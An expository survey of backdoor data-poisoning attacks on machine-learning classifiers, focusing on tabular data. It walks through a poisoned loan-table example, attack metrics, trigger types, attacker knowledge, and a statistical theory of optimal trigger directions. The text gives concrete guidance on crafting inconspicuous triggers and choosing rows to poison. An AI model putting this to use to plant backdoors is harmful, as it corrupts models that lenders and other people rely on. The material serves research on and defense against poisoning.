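# Backdoor attacks by adversaries who know the training-data distribution

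## Backdoors, triggers and the distribution of training data

In a backdoor attack on a machine-learning model, someone alters part of the training data so that the trained model contains a hidden rule. The model performs as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes backdoor attacks as a form of poisoning, its term for attacks on the training stage. Some poisoning attacks ruin a model's overall accuracy, which the owner can usually see in routine performance figures, but a backdoor leaves those figures almost unchanged.

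How easily the owner can find the altered data depends largely on the trigger. An attacker who knows nothing about the data has to invent a pattern and may well pick one that no genuine record contains, while one who knows which values are common and which occur together can build the trigger from those values and combinations.

### A backdoor in a loan table

Suppose that a bank trains a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, using ten (invented) past cases.

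| Applicant | Age | Years in current job | Housing | Income (thousand dollars) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1 | rents | 20 | defaulted |
| 2 | 22 | 1 | rents | 30 | repaid |
| 3 | 22 | 1 | with family | 20 | repaid |
| 4 | 22 | 3 | rents | 30 | defaulted |
| 5 | 45 | 20 | owns | 60 | repaid |
| 6 | 45 | 20 | owns | 40 | repaid |
| 7 | 45 | 3 | rents | 30 | defaulted |
| 8 | 45 | 1 | owns | 40 | repaid |
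| 9 | 60 | 20 | owns | 40 | repaid |
| 10 | 60 | 20 | rents | 20 | defaulted |

The columns between the applicant's number and the outcome are the features, and the outcome is the label. A decision tree classifies cases by applying a sequence of tests to their features. Here, a single test of whether the applicant rents is enough to get nine of the ten cases right. The tree predicts "defaulted" for renters and "repaid" for everyone else, and misclassifies only applicant 2.

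The attacker wants a loan that the bank would otherwise refuse. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) uses the same motive as its example. The target class, the label the attacker wants to obtain, is "repaid". The attacker chooses a trigger that combines an age of 22 with 20 years in the current job, then copies applicants 4 and 10, writes the trigger into both copies, changes their outcomes to "repaid" and slips them into the bank's records.

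| Added row | Age | Years in current job | Housing | Income (thousand dollars) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy of 4 | 22 | 20 | rents | 30 | repaid |
| Altered copy of 10 | 22 | 20 | rents | 20 | repaid |

The bank now trains on twelve rows. Training searches for the model parameters θ that make the total error as small as possible, and the poisoned rows enter that total on the same terms as the clean ones. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, write the objective as a sum of two parts, where L is the error on one row, x̂ a row with the trigger and t the target class:

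minimise over θ: Σ (clean rows) L(f(x), y) + Σ (poisoned rows) L(f(x̂), t)

The old one-question tree gets both poisoned rows wrong because both describe renters. Predicting "repaid" for every renter aged 22 would fix this but misclassify applicants 1 and 4, while predicting it for every renter with 20 years in the job would misclassify applicant 10. The backdoor is an exception that applies only to renters with both features. A tree with this exception gets the poisoned rows right and gives the same answers as the old tree for all ten genuine applicants.

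Some months later, a 45-year-old renter who earns $20,000 and has been in a job for one year applies for a loan. The model predicts a default if the renter fills in the form honestly, but repayment if the renter claims to be 22 with 20 years in the job. Testing the model on real past customers would not have revealed this to the bank, because none of them was 22 with 20 years in a job.

### Measuring an attack

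The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Authors do not all divide by the same number. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) takes the poisoned examples as a fraction of the finished training set, which for m poisoned rows added to n clean ones gives

poisoning rate = m / (n + m)

or 2/12, about 17 per cent, in the loan table. Pleiter and colleagues use m/n, which gives 20 per cent. At the rates that matter in practice the gap is trivial (1 per cent on one count is 0.99 per cent on the other). A larger discrepancy arises when an author counts only the rows of one class. In a forest-cover dataset that Pleiter and colleagues used, the target class had 6,075 training rows, so that poisoning 1 per cent of the class meant altering about 60 rows, or 0.016 per cent of the whole training set.

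Attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs classified as t) / (all triggered inputs)

This simple version can flatter an attack. Apply the trigger to all ten applicants and give them to the *clean* tree, which asks only about housing: it predicts "repaid" for the five who do not rent, and the attack appears to succeed half the time although there is no backdoor at all. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) avoids the problem by counting only inputs whose true label y differs from the target. With T(x) for the input after the attacker has inserted the trigger, the formula becomes

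attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

On this measure the clean tree scores 0 out of 4 and the poisoned tree 4 out of 4.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger:

clean accuracy = (clean test inputs classified correctly) / (all clean test inputs)

A backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs is useful mainly in comparison with the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on unpoisoned data. An attacker wants the difference to be too small to notice. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) calls accuracy on clean inputs "benign accuracy".

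The attack on the bank was a dirty-label attack, since the attacker changed two outcomes from "defaulted" to "repaid". In a clean-label attack the labels stay as they were. That restriction is realistic where somebody else does the labelling: NIST gives the case of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus tools assign the labels. In the loan table, a clean-label attacker could take applicant 2, a renter aged 22 who did repay, and change only the years in the job from 1 to 20. The result is identical in every field to the altered copy of applicant 4, so nobody could tell from the finished row which kind of attack had produced it. (With a photograph it is different, because a person can see that a picture of a dog bears the label "cat".)

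The clean-label attacker has few such rows to work with. Most applicants who repaid own their homes, and the model already predicts "repaid" for owners. Adding the trigger to applicant 6's row would therefore do little to increase the weight the model learns for the trigger. This fits NIST's observation that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

### Support, marginal distribution and joint distribution

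Three concepts from probability describe what an attacker may know about such a table. The support of a feature is the set of values with a probability above zero. Judging by the ten clean rows, the support of "years in current job" is 1, 3 and 20. The marginal distribution also gives the frequency of each value, regardless of the other features. Here, 1 year occurs in four rows, 3 years in two and 20 years in four. The joint distribution gives the frequency of combinations of values across features. Three of the ten rows combine an age of 22 with 1 year in the job, and none combine it with 20 years.

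Marginal distributions do not determine the joint one. Four applicants in ten are 22 and four in ten have 20 years of service, so if the two features were independent the combination would have a probability of

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

and one would expect it in one or two rows out of ten. It has a probability of zero, for the plain reason that nobody starts a job at the age of two. The altered copy of applicant 4 can now be set against the clean data, value by value:

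| | Age 22 | 20 years in job | Rents | Income 30 | Age 22 with 20 years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rows, out of 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Each value in this row is common, but the combination never occurs. A check of one column at a time will pass the row, however strict its limits, while a check of age and length of service together will reject it.

### Out-of-bounds, in-bounds and in-distribution triggers

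An out-of-bounds trigger has at least one value that never occurs in the clean data. Pleiter and colleagues built theirs by going past the top of a feature's range by a tenth of its width:

trigger value = max + 0.1 × (max − min)

This gives 60 + 0.1 × 40, or 64 thousand dollars, for income in the loan table. Such a value helps an attacker because the model can learn it easily, since it appears only next to the target label, and because no genuine customer will set off the backdoor by accident. However, anyone who sorts the income column will find the poisoned rows at the end of it. Tajalli and colleagues point out that an earlier attack on real loan data, by Xie and others, also changed six features to values above each one's maximum.

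Each value in an in-bounds trigger occurs in the clean data, though the combination may not. The pair used against the bank, age 22 and 20 years in the job, is a trigger of this kind. Pleiter and colleagues set three features to common values and verified that no clean row contained all three, though they noted that this is not guaranteed in theory. These triggers reached success rates close to 100 per cent on most of their datasets. The term is less precise for numerical features, because a value can lie within the range of the clean data without occurring in it. In the loan table, for example, the average time in the job is nine years, but no applicant has been in a job for nine years.

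An in-distribution trigger leaves the whole example plausible under the joint distribution. For example, no clean row combines an age of 60 with one year in the current job either, but a 60-year-old could plausibly have changed jobs last year. The ten rows alone cannot distinguish this pair from the impossible one, because both have a count of zero. It takes many more records, or some knowledge of working life, to see that this pair is missing only by chance, while the other cannot occur.

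*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) introduced the term "in-distribution trigger" for attacks on agents that learn by trial and reward. A trigger is in-distribution, by its definition, if the agent's environment can produce it as an observation. In the Atari game Breakout, for instance, the trigger might be the ball having a particular position, speed and direction. The definition requires only that the observation be possible, so one that occurs once in a million games would qualify. For a bank's table, plausibility is a more useful standard, because a possible row may still look very strange.

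A plausible trigger also creates problems for the attacker. Real 60-year-olds with new jobs will appear in the training data with their true outcomes, and those who defaulted will make the model less likely to learn the hidden rule. Others will apply after the model is in use and trigger the backdoor by accident, which gives the bank more chances to notice it. The attacker wants a combination that is rare enough to avoid such collisions but ordinary enough not to attract attention, and must know the joint distribution to find one.

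### The first attacks, on images

The earliest backdoor attacks used triggers that stood out from ordinary data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) assumed that a user had outsourced all of the training to a dishonest contractor. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner. They verified that this corner is always dark in clean images, so no genuine digit could set off the backdoor. In the terms used above, this is an out-of-bounds trigger, chosen by inspecting the data. For the single pixel, they tried all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honest network, and at most 0.09 per cent of the triggered images did not receive the attacker's label. They then put small stickers on pictures of stop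 signs, and the network classified over 90 per cent of the altered signs as speed-limit signs.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), published the same year, assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few examples. With a dataset of around 600,000 images, 57 poisoned photographs were enough for an attack on a face-recognition system to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. The trigger was a pair of purple sunglasses, which the attacker could blend into the training photographs at a fifth of full strength and then wear openly in front of the camera.

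This attacker had no access to the training data but could still have had a very good idea of its distribution. To simulate the attack, Chen and colleagues split one collection of faces into separate parts for training, for making the poison and for testing. The attacker never saw a training image but worked with images from the same source, prepared in the same way. The experiment therefore did not test an attacker who was also ignorant of the distribution.

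### Why tables are different

Methods from image recognition do not carry over directly to tables. All the pixels in an image share one scale, usually 0 to 255, so brightening any of them by 20 has much the same effect. In a table, each feature has its own range and typical values. Adding 20 to every number in the row of applicant 1 raises the age from 22 to 42, the time in the job from 1 year to 21, and the income from 20 to 40 thousand dollars. An attacker therefore has to choose a trigger value for each feature separately.

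Categorical columns constrain the attacker more, because the categories exclude one another. Many models need numbers as input, so engineers often replace a column such as housing with three columns, one for each category, and enter a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the other two (a one-hot encoding). A trigger that puts a 1 under both "rents" and "owns" uses values that are common in each column, but the combination describes no real person. The three entries then add up to two instead of one, so a single line of code can find every such row.

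Tables also have no spatial layout. A patch in an image covers neighbouring pixels, and image models detect local shapes of that sort, but the order of columns in a table is arbitrary, so no feature has neighbours. To compare their own attack with BadNets, Tajalli and colleagues had to invent an equivalent of the patch. An 8-by-8 square covers 64 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, about 8 per cent, so they changed a matching share of the table's features to random values within their valid ranges.

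Some features also affect a prediction far more than others. In the loan table, housing almost determines the prediction, so a trigger that changed "rents" to "owns" would produce a "repaid" prediction even from a model that nobody had poisoned. Pleiter and colleagues describe a feature's sensitivity as the rate at which the model's output changes with that feature. They warn that changing a highly sensitive feature sways the prediction but also raises the risk of detection. A poisoned image can be compared with the original pixel by pixel, but they point out that there is no agreed measure of how noticeable a change to a table row is.

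## What the attacker must know about the dataset

An attacker can tell by common sense that none of the bank's customers is 22 with 20 years in a job. For most combinations of values in a real table, the attacker needs data to tell whether they occur. A trigger that only has to work may require very little data, but much more is needed if it also has to look ordinary or work with only a few dozen poisoned examples.

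### Knowledge of the data and knowledge of the model

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean et al., 2018) describes an attacker along four dimensions. "Features" are the input features the attacker can read. "Algorithm" is the learning algorithm the attacker works with, which may differ from the victim's. "Instances" are the labelled training examples available to the attacker, and "leverage" is the set of features the attacker can change.

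Knowledge of the data covers features and instances, and knowledge of the model covers the algorithm. Leverage is a power, not a form of knowledge, but it also limits which triggers the attacker can use. For example, a loan applicant can exaggerate their years in a job. But a bank that checks passports will notice a false age, so a trigger that includes age would be useless there.

Suciu and colleagues measured how each gap in the attacker's knowledge affected an attack on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps with 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker added harmless, correctly labelled apps to the training data that shared some features with one particular malicious app, hoping the detector would then let that app through. This attack had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. An attacker with incomplete knowledge first tried the attack on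 a surrogate model, a model the attacker trained on available data to stand in for the victim's.

| What the attacker lacked | Success on the surrogate (%) | Success on the victim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| The settings of the learning algorithm | 38 | 35 |
| The learning algorithm itself | 42 | 33 |
| Nine tenths of the training apps | 69 | 27 |
| All the training apps, with 8,514 similar apps instead | 53 | 21 |
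| 40 per cent of the features | 77 | 12 |
| 80 per cent of the features | 79 | 3 |

Not knowing the data reduced the attacker's success more than not knowing the algorithm, and not knowing all the features reduced it most. Attackers who lacked features also greatly overestimated their chances. An attacker who knew a fifth of the features would have expected to succeed about 80% of the time but succeeded about 3% of the time.

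By contrast, hiding part of the data from the attacker made little difference for a neural network that classified small photographs. The attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time with full knowledge, 63 per cent with 39 per cent of each picture hidden, and 71 per cent with 66 per cent hidden. The hidden pixels were at the edges, which reveal little about the individual picture. A hidden column in a table could largely determine the prediction, as housing does in the loan table, so the malware result is probably a better guide for tables.

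It may still exaggerate the difficulty for a backdoor attacker. The malware attack had to move the boundary between harmless and malicious apps around one existing app, so it depended on which other apps were nearby. A backdoor attacker introduces a new pattern and attaches a label to it, which requires less knowledge of the nearby data.

### From column ranges to the full training set

Knowledge of the data comes in degrees, and each degree gives the attacker new options.

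| What the attacker knows | What this permits |
|---|---|
| The features and their valid ranges | A trigger without any impossible single value |
| Marginal frequencies | A trigger made of common values |
| Joint frequencies | A combination that is rare but plausible |
| Distributions within each class | Avoiding combinations that often occur with a different label |
| Labelled rows | Training a surrogate model and testing triggers on it |
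| The full training set | Exact counts, and a free choice of rows to poison |

Class distributions matter because the overall figures can hide a strong link between a feature and the label. Half of the ten clean rows in the loan table describe renters, but renters make up all four of the borrowers who defaulted and only one of the six who repaid. An attacker with only the overall figure might consider "rents" and "owns" equally good trigger values. An attacker with the figures for each class can see that "owns" already points to the attacker's label, "repaid", while "rents" points to default.

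Labelled rows let the attacker test the attack in advance, which frequencies alone do not directly allow. The attacker can poison a copy of the rows, train a surrogate model on it, and check whether the trigger works. The attacker can also use the surrogate to find which features affect the predictions most.

Real attackers do not always learn these things in this order. Anyone with a random sample of labelled rows can estimate all the frequencies, whereas a reader of published statistics may know only a population's marginal frequencies. Someone who supplies the data for a single class knows every example in that class but may know nothing about the others.

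### How many rows it takes to identify a rare combination

Suppose that a table has 100,000 rows and that the attacker is considering three values from three different columns, with marginal frequencies of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the columns were independent, the values would occur together with a probability of

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024

or in 2,400 rows. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, counted against the clean rows, the attacker adds 1,000 rows. Genuine rows with the combination would then outnumber the poisoned ones by more than two to one, and if most of them had a different label, the model would have little reason to learn the backdoor.

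The columns may not be independent, though, and the same marginal frequencies are compatible with the combination appearing in anywhere from zero to 20,000 rows. It would appear in 20,000 if every row with the rarest value also had the other two.

A sample of rows can narrow this range. Let p be the true share of rows with the combination. The probability that a random sample of 10,000 rows contains no case of it is

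(1 − p)^10,000

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/10,000. If the attacker finds no case in the sample, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is therefore 0.03 per cent, or 30 rows in 100,000. The 1,000 poisoned rows would outnumber these by more than thirty to one, so a few genuine examples with the wrong label should not matter much.

If none of n sampled rows contains the combination, the upper bound on its frequency is roughly 3/n. A sample of 300 gives a bound of 1 per cent, so if the attacker poisons 1 per cent of the table, genuine rows with the combination could still be as numerous as the poisoned ones. To be confident that poisoned rows outnumber genuine ones ten to one, the attacker needs a sample of about 3,000 rows at that poisoning rate, and 60,000 when poisoning 0.05 per cent.

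This calculation assumes that the attacker chose the combination before looking at the sample. An attacker who searches through 1,000 combinations, each with a true share of 0.03 per cent, should expect about 50 of them to be absent from the sample by chance. Searching one half of the sample and checking the chosen combination in the other half corrects for this. The sample must also come from the same population as the victim's data. Three values that often occur together among customers of the bank under attack might never occur together among customers of a bank in another country.

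### Attacks on tables with a tenth of the data

Tajalli and colleagues normally assume that the attacker has the whole training set, but in one experiment they gave the attacker only a tenth of it. Their attack, CatBack, uses a surrogate model to compute a shift for each column. They tested it on three neural networks designed for tabular data and on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table below gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the four models, in per cent, at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent. The last column is for the adapted version of BadNets, which uses random values and so requires no knowledge of frequencies.

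| Dataset | Rows | CatBack, all the data | CatBack, a tenth of the data | Random values within the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 11,162 | 88–100 | 52–83 | 73–100 |
| Adult Census Income | 32,561 | 93–100 | 88–95 | 53–100 |
| Credit Card Fraud | 284,807 | 95–100 | 99–100 | 100 |
| Forest Cover Type | 588,892 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 11,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

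The attacker's success rate barely fell on the three large datasets. Tajalli and colleagues attribute this to the number of rows that remained, which is plausible, since a tenth of HIGGS is still over a million rows. But random trigger values also succeeded almost every time on these datasets, so nearly any trigger seems to work on them. The results do not show how many rows an attacker needs when the task is harder.

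The two smaller datasets are more informative. On Bank Marketing, where a tenth of the data is only about 1,100 rows, CatBack did worse than random values on all four models. Against one of the neural networks, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for random values. On Adult Census Income, which has about three times as many rows, CatBack did better than random values on three of the four models. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the paper gives the poisoning rate only for CatBack, and the baseline may have used a different one. If the rates were the same, an attacker with a small sample may do better to ignore it than to optimise a trigger on it.

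The random trigger shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor with very little knowledge of the data, but it doesn't show that the poisoned rows would escape notice. A random value from the valid range may be one that hardly any customer has, whereas CatBack tries to keep the altered rows close to common values.

The experiments also support the distinction between knowing the data and knowing the model, since not knowing the victim's model evidently did not hinder the attacker much. CatBack cannot compute its shifts on XGBoost, so the attacker computed them on one of the neural networks and hoped they would work on XGBoost too. On both small datasets, the attacker with a tenth of the data had the highest success rate against XGBoost, at 83 and 95 per cent.

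### Attackers who see only one class

A data supplier may know one class very well and nothing about the rest. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plant dataset in which a local supplier provides all the photographs of a species that grows in only one region. This supplier cannot see the other classes or the victim's model, and poisons images only from the target class. The attack is therefore clean-label, and a typical image of the species is a poor carrier for the trigger.

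Their solution is to poison the least typical images. A network that somebody else has trained on a large public collection converts each image x into a latent representation z, the internal numbers that a neural network computes before its final output. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their representations:

d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(z, z′)

The attacker scores each image by its average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours in the target class, then poisons the images with the highest scores. The ordinary features of these images fit the class poorly, so the model relies more on the trigger to classify them correctly.

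CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With a BadNets patch on 500 of them, or 1 per cent, the attack's success rate was 45 per cent when the images were chosen at random and 92 per cent when they were chosen by score. The scores had a correlation of 0.50 with a measure of difficulty from a model trained on all ten classes, so the ranking recovered part of what an attacker could have learned from full access.

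The method was far less effective on GTSRB, a German dataset of traffic signs. When the attacker poisoned a tenth of the target class, the patch succeeded 6 per cent of the time with random selection and at most 11 per cent with selection by score. A trigger of faint wavy stripes succeeded 48 and 57 per cent of the time, respectively. Traffic signs look unlike the photographs used to train the public network, and GTSRB has more classes, which vary widely in size. The poisoned images also made up a smaller share of the dataset, 0.38 per cent instead of 1 per cent, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to the attacker's missing knowledge.

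Nguyen and colleagues also tested a substitute for the missing classes. The attacker combines the target class with Tiny ImageNet, a public set of everyday images, trains a surrogate on the mixture, and poisons the target-class images on which the surrogate makes the largest errors. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 500 images and a patch, this succeeded 81 per cent of the time, well above random selection but below the simpler method, which requires no extra data. An attacker with none of the victim's data relies entirely on such substitutes, so the attack's success depends on their quality. Even when the substitute data came from the same distribution as the victim's, as the 8,514 apps in the malware experiment did, success fell from 50 to 21 per cent.

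*Narcissus* (2022) describes another clean-label attack that requires examples only from the target class. The attacker combines these with public images from outside the task to optimise the trigger. With at most 0.05 per cent of the training data altered, the paper reports success rates 30 to 64 times as high as those of earlier clean-label attacks that had access to the whole training set. Since no rate can exceed 100 per cent, the earlier attacks must have succeeded at most about 3 per cent of the time, so the multiples partly reflect how weak those attacks were.

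Nguyen and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images (0.05 per cent of the training set), and it succeeded 56 per cent of the time on average over three runs. Poisoning the least typical images raised the success rate to 90 per cent, while poisoning the most typical ones lowered it to 13 per cent.

The triggers in these experiments were artificial patterns that genuine images do not contain, so it hardly mattered that the attacker could not see the other classes. It would matter if the trigger were a combination of ordinary values. In the loan table, an attacker who knew only the six customers who repaid could find a combination that is rare among them, but could not tell how often it occurs among the customers who defaulted. Any defaulters' rows that contain the combination would weaken the backdoor.

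### Choosing which examples to poison

Access to all the classes also helps a dirty-label attacker choose examples. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker has the complete training set but no knowledge of the victim's model, and can alter only a few images. Earlier methods scored each image separately and chose those with the highest scores. These images may be so similar that the model learns much the same thing from several of them.

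Yang and colleagues spread the poison over the data instead. They set aside the target class, convert the remaining images into latent representations with a public network, and divide these into as many clusters as there are images to poison. From each cluster they take the image closest to the centre. The aim is a low coverage error, the average squared distance from a candidate image to the nearest image in the poisoned set:

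Δ(S) = (1/|C|) × Σ (i in C) min (s in S) ‖h_i − h_s‖²

Here C is the set of candidates, S is the set chosen for poisoning, and h is an image's representation scaled to length one.

With a BadNets patch on 20 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, this selection achieved an average success rate of 98.3 per cent over five runs, compared with 81.2 per cent for random selection and 91.1 per cent for the best of five earlier methods. In Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes, the gain with 23 poisoned images was larger, from 68 to 96 per cent. Results there also varied more with random selection, which had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, compared with 2 for the clusters.

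As a control, Yang and colleagues selected images at random but took the same number from each class as their method did. The success rate on CIFAR-10 was 11 points lower than with their method. Forming the method's clusters separately within each class lowered the success rate by only about 1 point. So the benefit came mainly from knowing how images are distributed within classes, rather than how many to take from each.

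This method favours typical images, while Nguyen and colleagues look for odd ones, probably because the two attacks label poisoned images differently. A clean-label attacker has to find images whose ordinary features do not already account for the label. In a dirty-label attack, every poisoned image has a label that contradicts its content, so the attacker can concentrate on making the trigger work on all the kinds of image the model will receive. Outlying images are a poor choice for this purpose. When Yang and colleagues used a clustering method that gives such images more weight, the attack's success rate fell to about 51 per cent. They tested only images, and an attacker poisoning a table of loan data would need another way to measure how similar rows are.

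### Where attackers get their knowledge

Access to the full training set is realistic when the victim trains on public data. Yang and colleagues and Tajalli and colleagues envisage an attacker who downloads a dataset, poisons it and publishes the altered copy, although the victim must then use that copy instead of the original. A contractor who trains the model also has access to the full training set. Neither assumption is realistic for an outsider attacking a bank, because banks do not publish customer records.

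Partial access is easier to imagine. A broker who passes loan applications to a bank would have thousands of genuine rows, enough for the frequency checks described above, but only for the broker's own clients. The bank would record the outcomes itself, so the broker could alter the features but not the labels. The single-class supplier is more plausible for datasets of plants or faces than for loans, since a broker's clients include both people who repay and people who default.

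In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of their records. A dishonest participant knows the features, has its own labelled rows and sees the current model. But its rows may not be representative of the full data, and the bound of 3/n holds only for a random sample.

An ordinary applicant knows the least about the dataset. The application form shows many of the features and some of the permitted values, and official statistics give marginal frequencies for income or age, though only for the general population. The form omits features that the bank adds later, such as a credit agency's score. Suciu and colleagues note that security companies deliberately combine public features with undisclosed ones for protection.

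Even complete knowledge is of limited use to an attacker who cannot change the relevant values. In another experiment, Suciu and colleagues attacked a model that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and its data. The attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time in one scenario, but only 5 per cent when the attacker could influence fewer features.

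## Which input features make effective triggers

An attacker who can change several features has to choose which ones to use in the trigger, and the choice matters most when the attacker can poison only a few rows. Researchers have focused on how a feature's values are distributed and how much the model's predictions depend on that feature.

### A theory of constant shifts

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple attack mathematically. Each row of data is a list of numbers with a label of 0 or 1. The attacker picks each training row with probability ρ (the poisoning rate), adds the same list of numbers η (the trigger) to it, and sets its label to 0, the target class. The direction of η determines which features change and in what proportion, and its length ‖η‖ determines by how much. The attacker cannot interfere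 with the training process itself.

The argument depends on how far the poisoned rows overlap with the clean ones. If an ideal model learned the poisoned data perfectly, its predicted probability of label 1 for an input x would be

(clean rows at x with label 1) / (all clean rows at x + poisoned rows at x)

In the earlier example with 1,000 poisoned rows, the ideal model would give an applicant who matches the trigger a 3 per cent chance of default if 30 genuine defaulters also matched it, and a 71 per cent chance if 2,400 did. The attacker therefore wants to shift rows to feature values that few clean rows have.

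The proofs rest on three assumptions. Within each class, rows must become rarer with distance from the class average in every direction, as they do in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, although this need only hold far from the average. The measure of error must be reasonably smooth. Finally, the poisoned data must be as easy to learn as the clean data, in the sense that the model's error falls at the same rate as the number of rows grows. Under the first two, and for a long enough trigger, Wang and colleagues derive these upper bounds:

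error on clean rows ≤ r/(1 − ρ) + C × (h/(1 − ρ))^α

error on triggered rows ≤ r/ρ + C × (h/ρ)^α

Here r is the model's ordinary error on data like its training data, which usually shrinks as the table grows. The overlap is measured by h, which does not shrink with more data. To find h, compute the share of each class's clean rows that lie at least ‖η‖/4 from the class average along the trigger's direction, and take the larger share. C and α are constants that depend on the measure of error.

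A low poisoning rate, ρ, protects clean accuracy but weakens the guarantee that the backdoor will work. At a rate of 1 per cent, dividing by 1 − ρ in the clean-accuracy bound multiplies a term by only 1.01, while dividing by ρ in the backdoor bound multiplies a term by 100. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they put a faint patch on images of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded 41 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, 92 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent and 98 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. Clean accuracy was still 98 per cent with half the images poisoned, and fell to 42 per cent only when the rate reached 99 per cent.

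The theory assumes that the poisoned share ρ stays fixed as the table grows. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when ρ shrinks towards zero, but suspect the answer depends on the learning algorithm. For example, if a model takes a majority vote among the 25 most similar training rows, ten poisoned rows cannot outvote the other 15.

### The direction in which the data vary least

Theorem 3 applies these bounds to classes with a Gaussian distribution. The covariance matrix Σ records the variance of each feature and how each pair of features varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions through the data, and the eigenvalue of each one is the variance in that direction. For a trigger of fixed length s, the best choice is

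η = s × u

where u is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, σ. A shift of length s covers s/√σ standard deviations in this direction, more than in any other, so it leaves the fewest clean rows nearby. Strictly speaking, the proof shows that this direction minimises the bounds on the error, which does not guarantee that it minimises the error itself.

The theorem also covers how long the trigger must be. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean and on triggered rows both stay within a constant multiple of an unpoisoned model's error as the number of rows n grows. Suppose that the unpoisoned model's error falls in proportion to n^(−γ). With squared error as the measure, the attack succeeds if

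‖η‖² ≥ 32 × σ × γ × ln n

and fails if ‖η‖² stays below a smaller multiple of ln n, where the multiplier is less than 2σγ. The theorem does not settle the cases in between, which span at least a factor of 16 in squared length, or 4 in length. The logarithm appears because the share of Gaussian data beyond a given distance falls exponentially with the square of that distance.

The required trigger length grows slowly with the number of rows, n. Going from 10,000 rows to a million raises ln n by half, so the trigger has to be about 22 per cent longer. The requirement rises because an unpoisoned model becomes more accurate with more data and the poisoned model has to match that accuracy, not because a given trigger works less well on a larger table.

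If the data do not vary in some direction, Theorem 4 shows that a shift in that direction succeeds as a trigger, however small it is. Tables often have such directions. For example, if a bank stores both monthly and annual income, and the annual figure is always twelve times the monthly one, adding one dollar to the annual figure produces a row unlike any genuine one. Wang and colleagues use the theorem to explain why backdoors with invisible image triggers can work, since images tend to occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

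In practice, a model may fail to learn a very small difference. The corner pixels of the handwritten-digit images are always dark, so they have no variance and the theorem applies to a patch placed there. Wang and colleagues tested a two-by-two-pixel patch at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. At a brightness of 1 out of 255, the attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time and clean accuracy was 82 per cent. At a brightness of 30, both figures reached 99 per cent. The theorem concerns sufficiently flexible models and ever-growing datasets, and a real network trained on a fixed number of images evidently needed a brighter patch.

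### A simulation with two features

Wang and colleagues also tested the theory on artificial data with two features. The first averages −3 in class 1 and 3 in class 0, with a variance of 3 within each class. The second averages 0 in both classes and has a variance of 1/2. They drew 100 training rows, poisoned 20 per cent of them, and tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles. The model predicted each label from a weighted average of nearby training rows.

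The same length means something different for each feature. This table converts it into standard deviations.

| Trigger length | Along the first feature | Along the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 7.1 |

About one clean row in 12 lies more than 3 units from its class average along the first feature, compared with about one in 45,000 along the second.

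Over 20 repetitions, longer triggers reduced the error on both clean and triggered rows. The error on triggered rows varied greatly with the trigger's angle and was lowest when the trigger pointed along the second feature, as the theory predicts. The error on clean rows varied less, but was higher when the trigger moved rows from class 0 towards class 1.

But the simulation cannot show that low variance was the reason. The second feature also has the same average in both classes, which makes it useless for prediction. A trigger there leaves the useful feature unchanged, which could explain the result equally well. The upper bounds also require a trigger that points straight from class 0 to class 1 to be at least four times as long as the distance between the class averages. That distance is 6, so the trigger would have to be at least 24 long, but the longest one tested was 5.

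For tables, the best direction also depends on the units. Engineers often divide each feature by its overall standard deviation before training. In the simulation, the first feature has an overall variance of 12, of which 9 comes from the gap between the classes. Dividing by the overall standard deviation would leave it with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, compared with 1 for the second feature. The first feature would then be the direction of least variance, so the best direction under the theorem would switch from the second feature to the first. Because the columns of a table have no common scale, there is no obvious way to compare a change of five years in age with a change of $5,000 in income.

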